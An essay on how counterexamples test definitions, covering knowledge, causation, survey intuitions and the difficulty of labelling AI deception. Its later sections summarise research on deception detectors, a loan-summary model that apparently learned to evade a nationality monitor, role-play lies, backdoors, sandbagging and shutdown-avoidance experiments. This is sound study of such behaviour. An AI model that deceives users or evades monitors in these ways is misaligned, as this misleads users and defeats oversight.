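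Some impossibility proofs are uninformative because they depend on a trivial case or on an assumption that nobody needs. A poser who receives an impossibility proof should check for this first. For example, *On the Discrepancy Between Kleinberg's Clustering Axioms and k-Means Clustering Algorithm Behavior* (2017) notes that scale invariance and richness already contradict each other when there are only two points. Rescaling can turn the single distance between them into any other, so a scale-invariant method must always give the same result. It is sensible to exclude sets of two points, and Kuroda and colleagues consider only sets of at least four.

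A series of failed definitions is weaker evidence than a proof that the conditions cannot all be met. For example, the error and extensional conditions on deception could easily have seemed incompatible until Artiga and Paternotte replaced intention with function.

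## How much should a single counterexample count?

Philosophers trying to define knowledge also failed many times, without anyone proving that success was impossible. They started from the view that knowledge is justified true belief, meaning that someone knows a claim if it is true and they believe it with good reason. Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) gave two counterexamples to this view.

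In the better known of the two cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president tells Smith that Jones will get it. Smith has also counted ten coins in Jones's pocket, so he concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but he doesn't seem to know it.

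A natural repair is to require that the belief not rest on a falsehood. This excludes Smith's belief, which relied on the false claim that Jones would get the job. But in 1976 Alvin Goldman described someone driving through a district full of fake barns that are only fronts. The driver happens to look at a real barn and believes that it is a barn. He didn't infer this from anything false, because he simply looked. Many philosophers still deny that he knows it, since he would have believed the same about any of the fakes.

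Philosophers proposed more conditions for knowledge, and these met more counterexamples. Weatherson (2003) says in *What Good are Counterexamples?* that Robert Shope's book on these attempts contains "literally dozens" of cases that led philosophers to abandon an interesting account of knowledge. Weatherson contrasts this with ethics. Utilitarianism can imply that we should punish an innocent person when that has the best results. Most people find this wrong, but moral philosophers rarely treat it as an instant refutation. Weatherson thinks the epistemologists are usually the ones making the mistake.

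### Two rock-throwers

The effect of repeated counterexamples is easier to follow when definitions are exact enough for anyone to work out which cases they cover. Some definitions of *actual causation* are this exact. Actual causation is the relation between particular events, as when faulty brakes caused an accident. Courts often use the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. David Hume suggested something similar in 1748.

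The but-for test fails in a well-known case. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's aim is just as good, so the bottle would have shattered without her throw. By the test, her throw was not a cause. The philosopher David Lewis proposed looking for a chain of events, each of which depends on the one before. That doesn't help here because the shattering doesn't depend on Suzy's rock hitting the bottle, since Billy's would have hit it otherwise.

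Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, keep the but-for test and let us apply it in altered circumstances. They first describe the situation with equations. Suzy's rock hits if she throws it. Billy's rock hits if he throws it and Suzy's doesn't hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits. To find out what would have happened if Billy hadn't thrown, we set the variable for his throw to "no" and recalculate everything that depends on it.

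In the first version of their definition, from 2001, one event is a cause of another if it passes four checks:

1. Both events happened.
2. We can change some of the other variables so that the effect depends on the cause.
3. With the cause in place, the effect still happens after those changes, even if we return any of the remaining variables to their actual values.
4. No part of the cause is unnecessary. (Otherwise, lighting a match and sneezing could be the cause of a fire.)

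If we suppose that Billy doesn't throw, the bottle shatters if and only if Suzy throws, so her throw passes. For Billy's throw, the obvious change is to suppose that Suzy doesn't throw. Whether the bottle shatters then depends on his throw, but his throw fails the third check. His rock did not actually hit the bottle, and if we restore that fact while Suzy isn't throwing, the bottle doesn't shatter. No other change makes his throw pass either.

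### Repairs and their costs

In 2003, Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a counterexample to this version. One man loads a second man's gun, but the second man doesn't fire it. A third man loads and fires his own gun, killing a prisoner. If the second man had fired and the third had not, the death would have depended on the first man's loading the gun. The definition therefore counts the loading as a cause of the death, even though the second man's gun was never fired.

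Halpern and Pearl's 2005 version requires the effect to happen even if we make only *some* of the changes. If the third man doesn't fire and the second behaves as he actually did, the prisoner lives, so loading the unfired gun is no longer a cause. Under the 2001 version, a cause is always a single event, and other researchers had relied on this to work out how hard it is to compute causes. Halpern and Pearl claimed that this was still true of the 2005 version, but Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, showed that the repair allows causes that are combinations of events.

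The 2005 version also fails on a case in which an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard puts in an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. If the assassin had used the poison, survival would have depended on the antidote, so the definition counts the antidote as a cause of survival, though most people would say it wasn't.

In response, Halpern ranked situations by how normal they are and ignored those less normal than what actually happened. This helps with another case, in which an engineer switches a train from the left track to the right, and both tracks lead to the same place. The switch should not count as a cause of the train's arrival, but under the 2005 version it does, because we can suppose that the left track is blocked. The new rule excludes that supposition because a blocked track is abnormal. In a variant pointed out in 2014, both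 tracks really are blocked. If we suppose that the left track is clear, the switch becomes a cause of the train's *failure* to arrive. The new rule allows this supposition because a clear track is more normal than a blocked one.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) removes the option of changing the other variables. We may only hold some of them at their actual values. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, so we can hold that fixed. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle would then have survived, so her throw is a cause. Nothing we could hold fixed would make the bottle's breaking depend on Billy's throw. The third check becomes unnecessary because we never set the other variables to values they didn't actually have.

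| Possible cause | 2001 | 2005 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Billy's throw | No | No | No |
| Loading a gun that nobody fires | Cause | No | No |
| Lightning, when an arsonist's match would have burned the forest anyway | Cause | Cause | Part of a cause |
| Antidote, when there is no poison | Cause | Cause | Part of a cause |
| A vote for the loser, when the result is 17–2–0 | Cause | Cause | No |
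| Antidote, when the assassin adds poison only because of it | Cause | Cause | Cause |

In the voting example, if candidate A beats B by 17 votes to 2, none of the versions counts the votes for B as causes of A's victory. Strangely, the first two versions do count them if there is a third candidate, C, who gets no votes. This is because eight of A's supporters could have chosen C, making the vote 9–2–8 for A, B and C. In that case, A's victory would depend on each vote for B, since A and C would tie if one of B's two supporters switched to C.

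The forest burns if there is lightning or a match, and in the first antidote story the victim survives if there is an antidote or no poison. Both conditions hold in each story. The equations have the same form and the actual values match, so a definition that considers only equations and values cannot count the lightning as a cause without also counting the antidote as one. By 2008 Halpern had concluded that "there must be more to causality than just the structural equations".

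The 2015 version has to treat the two alike. Halpern suggests that what we ordinarily call a cause is often only part of a cause in the technical sense. That makes the lightning a cause again, but also the antidote. Halpern finds this fairly reasonable, and would use normality to exclude the antidote if necessary. The 2015 version also needs normality to handle the last row of the table. It is still an improvement, because it is simpler and easier to compute than the others and gives the right answer in more of the cases.

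Anyone defending one of these definitions can also reply that the equations model the case badly. If we add a variable for whether the match burned the forest *without* lightning, then under all three versions the lightning is a cause and the match is not even part of one. Halpern and Pearl regard this dependence on the model as a strength, because it focuses the argument on which model best represents the situation. That is reasonable when there is an independent reason to include a variable, as there is for whose rock hit the bottle. But if we may add variables whenever a verdict looks wrong, hardly any case can count against the definition.

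### Too few examples

In *Actual causation: a stone soup essay* (2010), Glymour and colleagues argue that testing definitions against examples and counterexamples will not lead to a correct definition of actual causation. They say philosophers are generalising from a tiny fraction of the possible cases, and that cases with more causes raise new puzzles.

The number of possible cases grows fast with the number of causes. If an outcome depends on two yes-or-no causes, there are 16 possible rules for how it depends on them. There are 256 rules for three causes, 65,536 for four and about 4.3 billion for five. Many of these are the same rule with different labels, but at least half a million distinct rules remain for five causes, and a few dozen examples about bottles and assassins cover almost none of them.

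In one of their own examples, five people on a ranch vote on whether to go on a round-up or stay by the campfire. If the first two agree, they decide. If the other four all vote against the first person, the first person decides. Otherwise the majority wins. The first two vote for the round-up and the other three for the campfire, so everyone goes on the round-up. The 2001 and 2005 definitions count all five votes as causes of the round-up, even the three against it. The 2015 definition counts only the first person's vote. Halpern's intuition is that the first two votes were causes, and all three definitions agree with him once we add variables for which rule decided the outcome.

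The numbers alone are weaker evidence than they seem. Newton's law of gravity covers infinitely many cases, and a modest number of observations gave good evidence for it because the law is so simple. It matters more whether definitions that work for small cases also work for larger ones. The record is poor, since two definitions that handled the rock-throwers failed with five voters and again with three candidates. Larger cases matter in practice. In *Actual Causality*, a review of Halpern's book of the same name, Rosenberg and Glymour describe the aim as a theory that people can apply to difficult cases in technology, law and everyday life, and such cases often have many causes.

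Critics have many alternatives to test. Hitchcock (2021) lists 15 works that try to refine the definition within the same formalism, and says the list is incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* reports that forty years of discussion have cast doubt on any simple definition of this kind.

### Overruling the verdict

Weatherson argues that when a theory and an intuition conflict, we should sometimes keep the theory. Intuitions about other subjects are often wrong. Many people judge that two claims are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone, and for thousands of years many people thought slavery was acceptable. Our intuitions about knowledge are also hard to check. Galileo's contemporaries could test a telescope by pointing it at a distant mountain and then going there to look, but we have no similar test for intuitions.

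Weatherson judges a theory by four criteria. The theory should contradict few intuitions, have no unacceptable theoretical consequences, pick out something theoretically important, and be simple. The theory that knowledge is justified true belief does badly on the first criterion but may do better than its rivals on the other three.

A counterexample also counts for less if we can explain why it misleads us. Gilbert Ryle thought that an action like scratching one's head was neither voluntary nor involuntary, because it sounds odd to call it either. Paul Grice had a better explanation of the oddness, which is that we don't usually call an action voluntary unless something about it seems suspect. So scratching one's head can be voluntary even though it is odd to say so, and we can keep the simpler account of "voluntary".

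One objection is that a word means whatever its users apply it to, so anyone who says that Smith knows about the coins has merely changed the meaning of "know". Weatherson replies, following Lewis, that a word refers to whichever category best combines naturalness with fit to usage. On this view, people who once said that whales were fish were wrong, even though everyone around them said the same. This theory of meaning is controversial, but someone who wants to replace a vague concept doesn't need it. They can depart from usage on purpose, as Carnap did with *fish*, without claiming that everyone else was mistaken.

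Weatherson doesn't insist that knowledge is justified true belief, and ends with what may be a better argument against that view, suggested by Peter Klein. Some beliefs are justified in some sense *because* they are true, as when we see a cup on the table. In other cases, like Smith's, the belief is both justified and true only by coincidence. Justified true belief therefore seems to be two rather different things under one name. Weatherson notes that few of the examples in Shope's book could support an argument like this.

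### Fitting the mistakes

Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, describes the habit of dropping a theory after one apparent counterexample as "error-fragile", a term from Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg. A single wrong verdict about a case can lead philosophers to reject a true theory, and they may never go back to it. Even when each verdict is quite reliable, at least one error is likely across many verdicts. If 100 standard verdicts about knowledge each have a 98% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one is wrong.

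In *Heuristics*, Williamson (2023) argues that many wrong verdicts come from rules of thumb that almost everyone uses. One of these is that small changes don't matter. If we read that Mary was in London, took a step towards a man and slapped him, we assume that she was still in London when she did. This is usually sensible. But the same rule suggests that losing one hair never makes anyone bald, and if we apply it often enough, we conclude that nobody ever goes bald. Most people seem to share Gettier's verdict about Smith, but agreement alone can't rule out an error of this kind, because people who use the same rule will make the same mistake.

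Williamson compares what happens next to a familiar error in statistics. Suppose that y is always equal to x, and we measure it at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. We get 0, 1, 3, 3 and 4, so the middle measurement is wrong. The curve

y = x + ¼ x(x − 1)(x − 3)(x − 4)

passes through all five points, but at x = 6 it gives 51 instead of 6. The best straight line, y = x + 0.2, misses every point slightly and gives 6.2. It also misses the wrong measurement by much more than the others, which tells us where to look for a mistake. The curve gives no such warning, because it fits the mistake perfectly.

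This is overfitting, and Williamson thinks the long search for a definition of knowledge is a classic case. Defenders added a requirement whenever a definition included too much and an alternative condition whenever it included too little. The definitions did not converge and kept failing on new cases. They also became implausible as accounts of an everyday concept, because people use words like "know" and "cause" instantly, while applying one of the later definitions is more like applying a complicated law.

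There is no exact way to tell when a definition has become too flexible. A wave has fewer adjustable numbers than a cubic curve (three, for its height, frequency and position, rather than four), but with a high enough frequency it can fit all sorts of data that have nothing to do with waves. Extra flexibility is sometimes worth having. Williamson's own example is Saul Kripke's work on the logic of possibility and necessity, which succeeded by adding possible worlds to the existing models. A comment quoted on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2025) objects that overfitting is only "a very rough description" of what happens in the study of language, where a new theory usually does more than add the data to the old one.

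### When a counterexample deserves its weight

Williamson thinks justified true belief is a bad theory of knowledge. Anyone who defends it by blaming the verdict about Smith on a rule of thumb would have to identify the rule, give independent evidence that people use it, and show how it produces the verdict. They would also have to explain why "know" refers to justified true belief and not to something that fits our use of the word better. Williamson knows of no promising attempt to do this.

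Williamson also has an argument that doesn't depend on Smith. If one claim is true but you have no opinion about it, and another is false but you believe it for good reasons, you can justifiably believe that at least one of the two is true. You will be right, but only by luck. In simple formal models, a person "knows" a claim under the definition exactly when it has this form, with one part true and the other justifiably believed. Gettier's second counterexample also has this form. Like Klein's argument, this suggests that Gettier had found a fault in the definition itself.

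Other counterexamples have also exposed real errors. Ville's counterexample to von Mises's definition of randomness worked against any list of selection rules and led to a better definition. The lightning and antidote cases have matching equations and actual values, so anyone who wants different verdicts about them has to reject every definition that uses only those. The unfired gun case helped start the series of revisions that ended in a simpler definition of causation.

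Ville's counterexample counts for more because he had a proof. Outside mathematics, as Mizrahi argues, a counterexample shows only that either the theory is false or some other assumption is, such as the assumption that intuitive judgements about cases are a good way of finding the truth.

We can also learn something from a group of counterexamples that we couldn't learn from just one. Weatherson, drawing on William Ramsey, notes that critics of definitions of "game" find games that lack one of the proposed features. We would expect this if games are a loose family with no feature in common. But counterexamples to definitions of knowledge are nearly always cases that have all the proposed features and still don't seem to be knowledge. This suggests that the definitions are missing something, even if we doubt some of the verdicts.

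### What to do with a failed case

Someone who asks for a definition of deception will probably receive a good one that gets one of the test cases wrong. They should first ask what supports the verdict on that case besides intuition. The verdict that an honest mistake is not deception has strong support, because a laboratory needs to tell the two apart whatever anyone's intuitions are. There is much less support for the verdict that hiding part of a newspaper deceives its reader. Someone who proposes a definition and wants to overrule a verdict should have to meet something like Williamson's demands. They should explain what misleads people about the case and give evidence from elsewhere that it does.

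The next step is to look for more cases of the same kind. If they are common or easy to construct, as Gettier's are, the fault is probably in the definition. White lies are common, so a definition of deception that excludes them has a serious problem. The surgeon who gives someone a false belief about vampires is much more isolated and fantastic. Some philosophers call such cases "spoils to the victor", meaning that we should accept whatever the best theory implies about them. A clause that only excluded the surgeon would not be worth adding.

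A repair should do more than remove the case that prompted it. The best sign is a definition that becomes simpler while getting more cases right, as Halpern's did in 2015. A longer definition can also be an improvement, but it should then do better on cases its author hasn't seen. This check is especially useful with language models, which tend to lengthen the definitions they repair. The old cases and theorems also need rechecking, since the 2005 repair invalidated a result that its authors thought still held.

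If every repair is worse than the failure, the proposer should keep the simple definition and record the failure next to it. A later theory may explain the case, or the verdict may turn out to be wrong. The proposer could also narrow the definition's scope. For example, a definition meant only for language models doesn't have to classify butterflies correctly. But whoever poses the problem should ask for that restriction at the start, because a proposer who can add restrictions later can exclude any counterexample.

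## Who decides the right verdict on a test case?

A test case counts against a definition only if we are more confident of the verdict on the case than of the definition. For decades, philosophers thought that Gettier's cases easily met this standard. They had asked almost only other philosophers, nearly all of whom agreed that Smith's justified true belief that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket is not knowledge.

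### Surveys about knowledge

In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues gave university students a similar case, which Kim and Yuan reprint in *No Cross-Cultural Differences in Gettier Car Case Intuition*. Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for many years, so Bob thinks she drives an American car. He doesn't know that someone has stolen the Buick, or that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to say whether Bob knows that Jill's car is American or only believes it.

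Most students from Western backgrounds said that he only believes it, compared with 43% of the East Asian students and 39% of the South Asian students. Machery, Stich and colleagues (2015), in *Gettier Across Cultures*, point out that each of these two Asian groups had just 23 members. If two more East Asian students had given that answer, most of their group would have agreed with the philosophers.

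Kim and Yuan repeated the 2001 study with the same case and found no evidence of a cultural difference. *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists theirs as the only replication of the study and records it as failed. John Turri presented one of the 2001 cases in stages to 27 people in India, and 85% of them denied that it was a case of knowledge.

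Machery and colleagues surveyed 521 people in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan, in their own languages. In one story, Paul's wife, Mary Jones, is late home from work, so he calls the local hospitals. One has admitted a Mary Jones after a car crash, and he rushes out to drive there. That patient is a different Mary Jones, but Paul's wife has had a heart attack and is in another hospital. The researchers asked participants whether Paul knows that his wife is in hospital.

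The answers depended on the options participants were given. When the options were "he knows" and "he doesn't know", nearly two thirds of the Indian participants, who spoke Bengali, said that he knew, while most people in the other countries said that he didn't. When the second option was that he *feels* like he knows but doesn't actually know, most people in all four countries chose it, and the differences between countries disappeared. Machery and colleagues suggest that the usual Bengali word for "know" doesn't always distinguish knowing from believing.

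Far fewer people chose the longer option when the story was about a man looking at a red table in good light, an ordinary case of knowledge, which suggests that the option's wording wasn't simply leading people to choose it. A better reason for caution is that the researchers excluded people who didn't judge the beliefs in the stories to be justified, which left only 245 of the 521. Excluding them is reasonable, since someone who thinks Paul's belief is unjustified isn't judging a Gettier case, but it means that the agreement holds only among people who already agreed about part of the story.

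In *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, Machery, Stich and colleagues tested the hospital story at 24 sites in 17 languages. They recruited 2,838 people and analysed the answers of 2,230. With the longer option, about 70% to 90% of people denied that Paul knew at 23 of the 24 sites, including one among the Nasa people of Colombia, a non-industrial society. The exception was a group of 21 Bedouins in Israel, too few to tell us much. With the plain question, about half of the sites had no clear majority, and in France, Italy, Lebanon and Iran most people said Paul *did* know.

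Personality also made a difference. If 80% of the least conscientious people denied that Paul knew, an effect of the observed size would mean that about 60% of the most conscientious people denied it. Machery and colleagues argue that we should suspend judgement if we have no reason to prefer one group's judgement to another's. That seems too strong, since most people in both groups give the same answer in this example.

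So the philosophers' verdict has held up fairly well for stories like Paul's, but we can't assume the same for other cases. In *Authentic and Apparent Evidence Gettier Cases Across American and Indian Nationalities*, Gonnerman, Singh and Toomey studied the finding that people are less willing to attribute knowledge when the evidence for a belief only appears genuine, and some of their results differed between the two countries. In Daily Nous' *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences*, Machery and Stich maintain that philosophical intuitions in general vary significantly between demographic groups.

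### Was the model really deceiving anyone?

Whoever writes a Gettier story can stipulate the facts, including what the characters believe. But someone who uses a real transcript of an AI system as a test case has to find out what the system believed and was trying to do.

To test whether a deception detector works, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that the lack of such examples is the main obstacle to research on detecting *strategic* deception, where a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

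Verdicts are hard to reach partly because a reflex can look like a strategy. Suppose a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden when its owner lets it out. It may understand that whining gives its owner a false belief, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. Researchers have also trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. This model probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

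A less artificial example is a model that summarised loan applications for a second model, which made the decisions. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities but penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have been planning to evade the monitor, or it may just have acquired a habit of being harsh about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues would guess that it was a habit, but think that only further investigation could show which it was.

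The functional definitions of deception would probably count the dog as deceptive either way, because its whining works by misleading its owner. Anyone who labels the dog has therefore already chosen between the definitions, and can't use the label as independent evidence for that choice.

Role-play causes a different problem. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. After an incident that only the agent knows about, the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. MASK would label this answer dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone.

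They also asked Gemini who was most likely to have written prompts like this one. It often answered an AI safety researcher or a machine learning engineer, but rarely gave those answers for prompts from real products. This is suggestive, though a model may not consider whether a scene is real until someone asks.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it kept saying so even after they told it to stop role-playing. The same request almost always ended the MASK performances, and it also worked when they had told Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen. They conclude that the plain statement changed the model's belief about its identity, so its answer was an honest mistake. Another explanation is that "stop role-playing" works for ending a pretence but means little to a model that nobody asked to pretend. Gemini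 did return to its original identity after long questioning and convincing evidence, which fits a change of belief but also fits an instruction that the model eventually stopped following.

Even when a model plainly says something false, its answer can get conflicting labels because each label is based on a different question. In another MASK scenario, a visitor asks whether a church's staff know of any rodents in the building. The model admitted they did, but invented the reassuring details that the rodents stayed well away from the sanctuary and that a pest control company was dealing with them. MASK labelled the answer honest because it checked only whether the model had lied about what the staff knew. A second model that read the whole conversation labelled it a lie. In such cases, Smith and colleagues often sided with the second model.

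### Ways around the missing labels

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and think all of them are useful but not sufficient. One is to look for statements that the model believes to be false, without asking whether it means to mislead anyone. These are easier to produce, and most lies involve them. But a detector for such statements would miss Pavel, who deceived Trofim by telling the truth, unless someone asked him follow-up questions that forced him to lie. Researchers would still have to find out what the model believes.

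Researchers could instead label test cases using the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. If the model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is usually clear. But if researchers treat everything else as honest, they will mislabel any deception that the model doesn't write down. A detector that had only learned to spot incriminating sentences would then get a perfect score.

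Another option is to train a known false belief into a model, then train the model to conceal it. Researchers must first check that the model acquired the belief, which is less likely if the belief is implausible. If the concealment training works, the model will no longer give answers that confirm it has the belief, so it would help to choose a belief that also affects other behaviour. For example, a model that believes the user is a woman may write to the user differently even if it won't say why.

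Studying agents at work seems more promising. A coding agent can say one thing and do another, so its actions provide evidence about its beliefs that a chatbot's answers don't. But realistic settings also allow more explanations of what the agent did. The remaining workaround is to hope that detectors trained on simple cases also work on strategic deception. They might, but nobody could show that they do without labelled examples of strategic deception.

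An appendix to the paper describes a proposed test that needs no labels for individual statements. Two equally skilled players compete in a game that rewards lying, and only one of them has the detector. If the detector works, that player should win more than half of the games. The detector might just learn which roles in the game tend to involve lying, so researchers would have to try it on other games too. This seems a good test of a detector but not of a definition, because a detector could help a player win by picking up something that merely tends to accompany deception.

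### What would count as a belief?

A model that says it is Qwen is lying only if it believes it is some other model, such as Gemini. So anyone who uses the word "believes" in a definition of deception must also define belief. We can often infer what an animal believes from what it does, because we have a good idea of what it wants, but we are often unsure what a language model believes or wants.

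Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose adequacy conditions for this second problem. They look inside the model for patterns of activity that mark sentences as true or false. The better such a representation meets four conditions, the more reason there is to call it a belief:

- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right about questions to which we expect the model to know the answer.
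- *Coherence*: it is consistent, doesn't change when we rephrase a sentence, and extends to combinations such as "A and B".
- *Uniformity*: we can read it in the same way whatever the subject, from cities to numbers.
- *Use*: the model relies on it in deciding what to write.

Accuracy belongs on the list because true beliefs should help explain why models are so capable, but it isn't enough by itself. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity, to tell true sentences from false ones. The probes did well, but none of the sentences contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

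We can test coherence without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model shouldn't believe that it is both even and odd. However, a representation of what most Westerners believe might be about as coherent as a representation of what is true.

Uniformity is partly for the researchers' benefit, since it would let them read a model's beliefs on subjects where they don't know the answers. There is weak evidence against uniformity, as Marks and Tegmark found that the pattern for truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

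Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by altering it and checking how the model's behavior changes. If they make a model represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, it should give worse advice about what to bring in the rain. This is harder to test in most tasks because nobody has a good overall account of how the model decides what to write. Both honest and deceptive models would do better with true beliefs.

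Herrmann and Levinstein accept that language models may have nothing that meets these conditions, in which case they think it would not be very helpful to say that the models have beliefs. Smith and colleagues require only that attributing a belief helps to predict behaviour, not that the model has an internal representation. The same model could therefore count as having lied under one paper's account but not the other's.

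The regress stops at easy cases. We can be confident that a capable model believes that Paris is in France, if it believes anything, and the accuracy condition needs only cases like that. But the laboratory wants to know whether its coding model believed that the repair was unfinished. A probe that works for capital cities can be used to answer that only if the representation is fairly uniform across topics. The four conditions also don't help much with Qwen, because Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately leave open how beliefs should persist or change during a conversation.

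### Lessons from a chimp

Psychologists had similar trouble when they tried to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares that work with research on AI scheming, where an AI covertly and strategically pursues goals that people didn't intend.

A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". This impressed many people, but researchers had not worked out what would count as evidence of language and relied on recognising it when they saw it. The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild chimpanzees. When he recorded Nim's sessions and analysed them systematically, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One sixteen-sign "sentence" consisted of repeated requests for an orange. Nim may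 have learned only that making lots of signs brought food sooner.

Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions and clear theories, and describes models in language that the findings don't support. For example, one study of models playing chess counted an unexpected move as a possible attempt to hack the game because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, but the model might also have played badly. In a study of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, the researchers told or trained the model to underperform, so the results might only show that models do what people ask.

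They also suggest a control for experiments in which models avoid shutting down. Many of these experiments instruct the model both to finish a task and to shut down. Researchers could test whether models waver as much between conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend. If they do, the original result is weaker evidence that the model wants to stay on.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that how bad scheming would be shouldn't affect our assessment of whether it is happening. They are replying to the objection that we should accept weaker evidence of scheming because it could be catastrophic. They are right, although the potential harm can affect what we do. A laboratory can reasonably take precautions because of an ambiguous transcript, but it shouldn't add the transcript to a set of test cases as a settled example of deception.

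Summerfield and colleagues concede that the comparison with apes fails in one respect, because AI systems are improving quickly. Another difference helps AI researchers, who can return a model to exactly the same starting point and change one sentence of the prompt. Nobody could do this with the chimpanzee Nim.

### Leaving a case open

Terrace made progress without a complete definition of language because he had a rival explanation and a way to look for evidence of it. Someone posing the problem of defining deception can similarly mark a disputed case as open and say what would decide it, instead of guessing the verdict. In the table below, the test for the dog comes from Smith and colleagues, and the other tests apply the same idea.

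| Open case | Evidence of strategic deception | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dog whining at the door | It gives up when its owner is clearly sceptical | It carries on whatever its owner believes |
| Model that answers Alice wrongly | It stops when Alice already knows the answer | It answers her wrongly anyway |
| Agent under the White House | It also lies when it has good reason to think the situation is real | It lies only in scenes that read like fiction |
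| Gemini, told that it is Qwen | It relies on being Gemini when nobody is asking who it is | It relies on being Qwen even then |

None of these tests is conclusive. For instance, a dog might be trying to fool its owner and fail to notice that the owner is sceptical. But the tests give people who disagree about the verdict something to investigate.

Some cases, such as the laboratory's coding model, are open both because we don't know enough about the model and because we disagree about what deception is. We can separate these two problems by stipulating the facts. Suppose the model represents the repair as unfinished and says that it has finished so that the user will believe it. Nearly everyone would call that deception, so it can be a required case. If the model instead represents the repair as finished, and has never gained anything from a false report, its report is a mistake and can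 be an excluded case. We can test a definition against both cases now, and use experiments to find out which one the real model is more like.

The real model may differ from both. Perhaps it represents the repair as finished, but only because training rewarded false reports that graders believed. The definitions still disagree about this case even though we have stipulated all the relevant facts, so no experiment on the model could settle the disagreement. A survey could show whether most people would call it deception, but a laboratory that wants to replace the ordinary concept has to decide the case based on its purpose for the new one.

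A definition can't fail on a case with no verdict, so if the poser marks every difficult case as open, almost any definition will pass. The poser should keep the cases whose verdicts have good support, such as honest mistakes, and leave a case open only when they can say what the disagreement is about. Before anyone proposes a definition, the poser should also choose the tests that would settle the open cases, so that proposers can't pick whichever test suits their own definition. If an experiment later settles an open case, that case can serve as a new test of definitions whose proposers didn't know the result.

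## How well do language models propose, attack and repair definitions?

Philosophy graduate students sometimes play a game in which one person defines a concept, another looks for a counterexample, and the first repairs the definition. Drucker and Mahowald (*The Counterexample Game*, 2026) had language models play it. Their experiment tests fairly directly whether a research agent could do the kind of work that philosophers did on knowledge and causation.

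They chose 20 everyday concepts, ten nouns and ten verbs, including *friend*, *game*, *expert* and *to lie*. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple first definition of each, such as "A person you like who also likes you" for *friend*. In each round, one instance of a model described a case that the current definition supposedly got wrong, and another instance revised the definition. The revising instance had instructions not to switch to a different concept, make the definition trivial or merely list exceptions.

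The game had two versions, each run six times for each concept. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds per run, for a total of 6,000 rounds. In the other, Claude Opus 4.5 played against itself for 10 rounds per run, for a total of 1,200. The models saw all the earlier definitions and counterexamples in half of the runs, and only the current definition in the rest.

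Because Drucker wrote the first definitions, the game doesn't test whether a model can propose a good one from scratch. There is little other evidence on whether models can do this. The *AI Philosophy Competition*, which invited essays written mainly by AI on any philosophical topic, may provide some. Its judges, who include the philosopher David Chalmers, are due to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

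### Judging objections

Drucker and Mahowald relied on Opus 4.5 to decide which counterexamples were valid. To check its verdicts, they and three philosophy graduate students judged 60 counterexamples from early rounds of the Opus games. On average, the five people accepted 32% of them, while Opus accepted 60%.

Some cases were easy. One definition of *game* was an activity done for fun, and the counterexample was a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying the game. Opus and all five people accepted the counterexample, since poker is still a game. A definition of *neighbour* required close proximity, and the counterexample was a rural family whose nearest neighbour lives two miles away. They all rejected the second counterexample, because two miles can count as close in the countryside.

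Opus accepted children's make-believe with no fixed rules as a counterexample to a definition of *game*, but four of the five people said that such make-believe is not a game. Opus's stated reason was that developmental psychologists and game theorists classify make-believe as a game, though game theorists are an odd authority here because they study strategic choices.

Drucker and Mahowald measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa between Opus and each of the five people averaged 0.33, with a range of 0.23 to 0.46. For pairs of people, it averaged 0.27, with a range of 0.10 to 0.38. Kappa between Opus and the majority of the five people was 0.42, but it would be unfair to compare this with the figures for pairs of people, because a majority of five is steadier than any one person.

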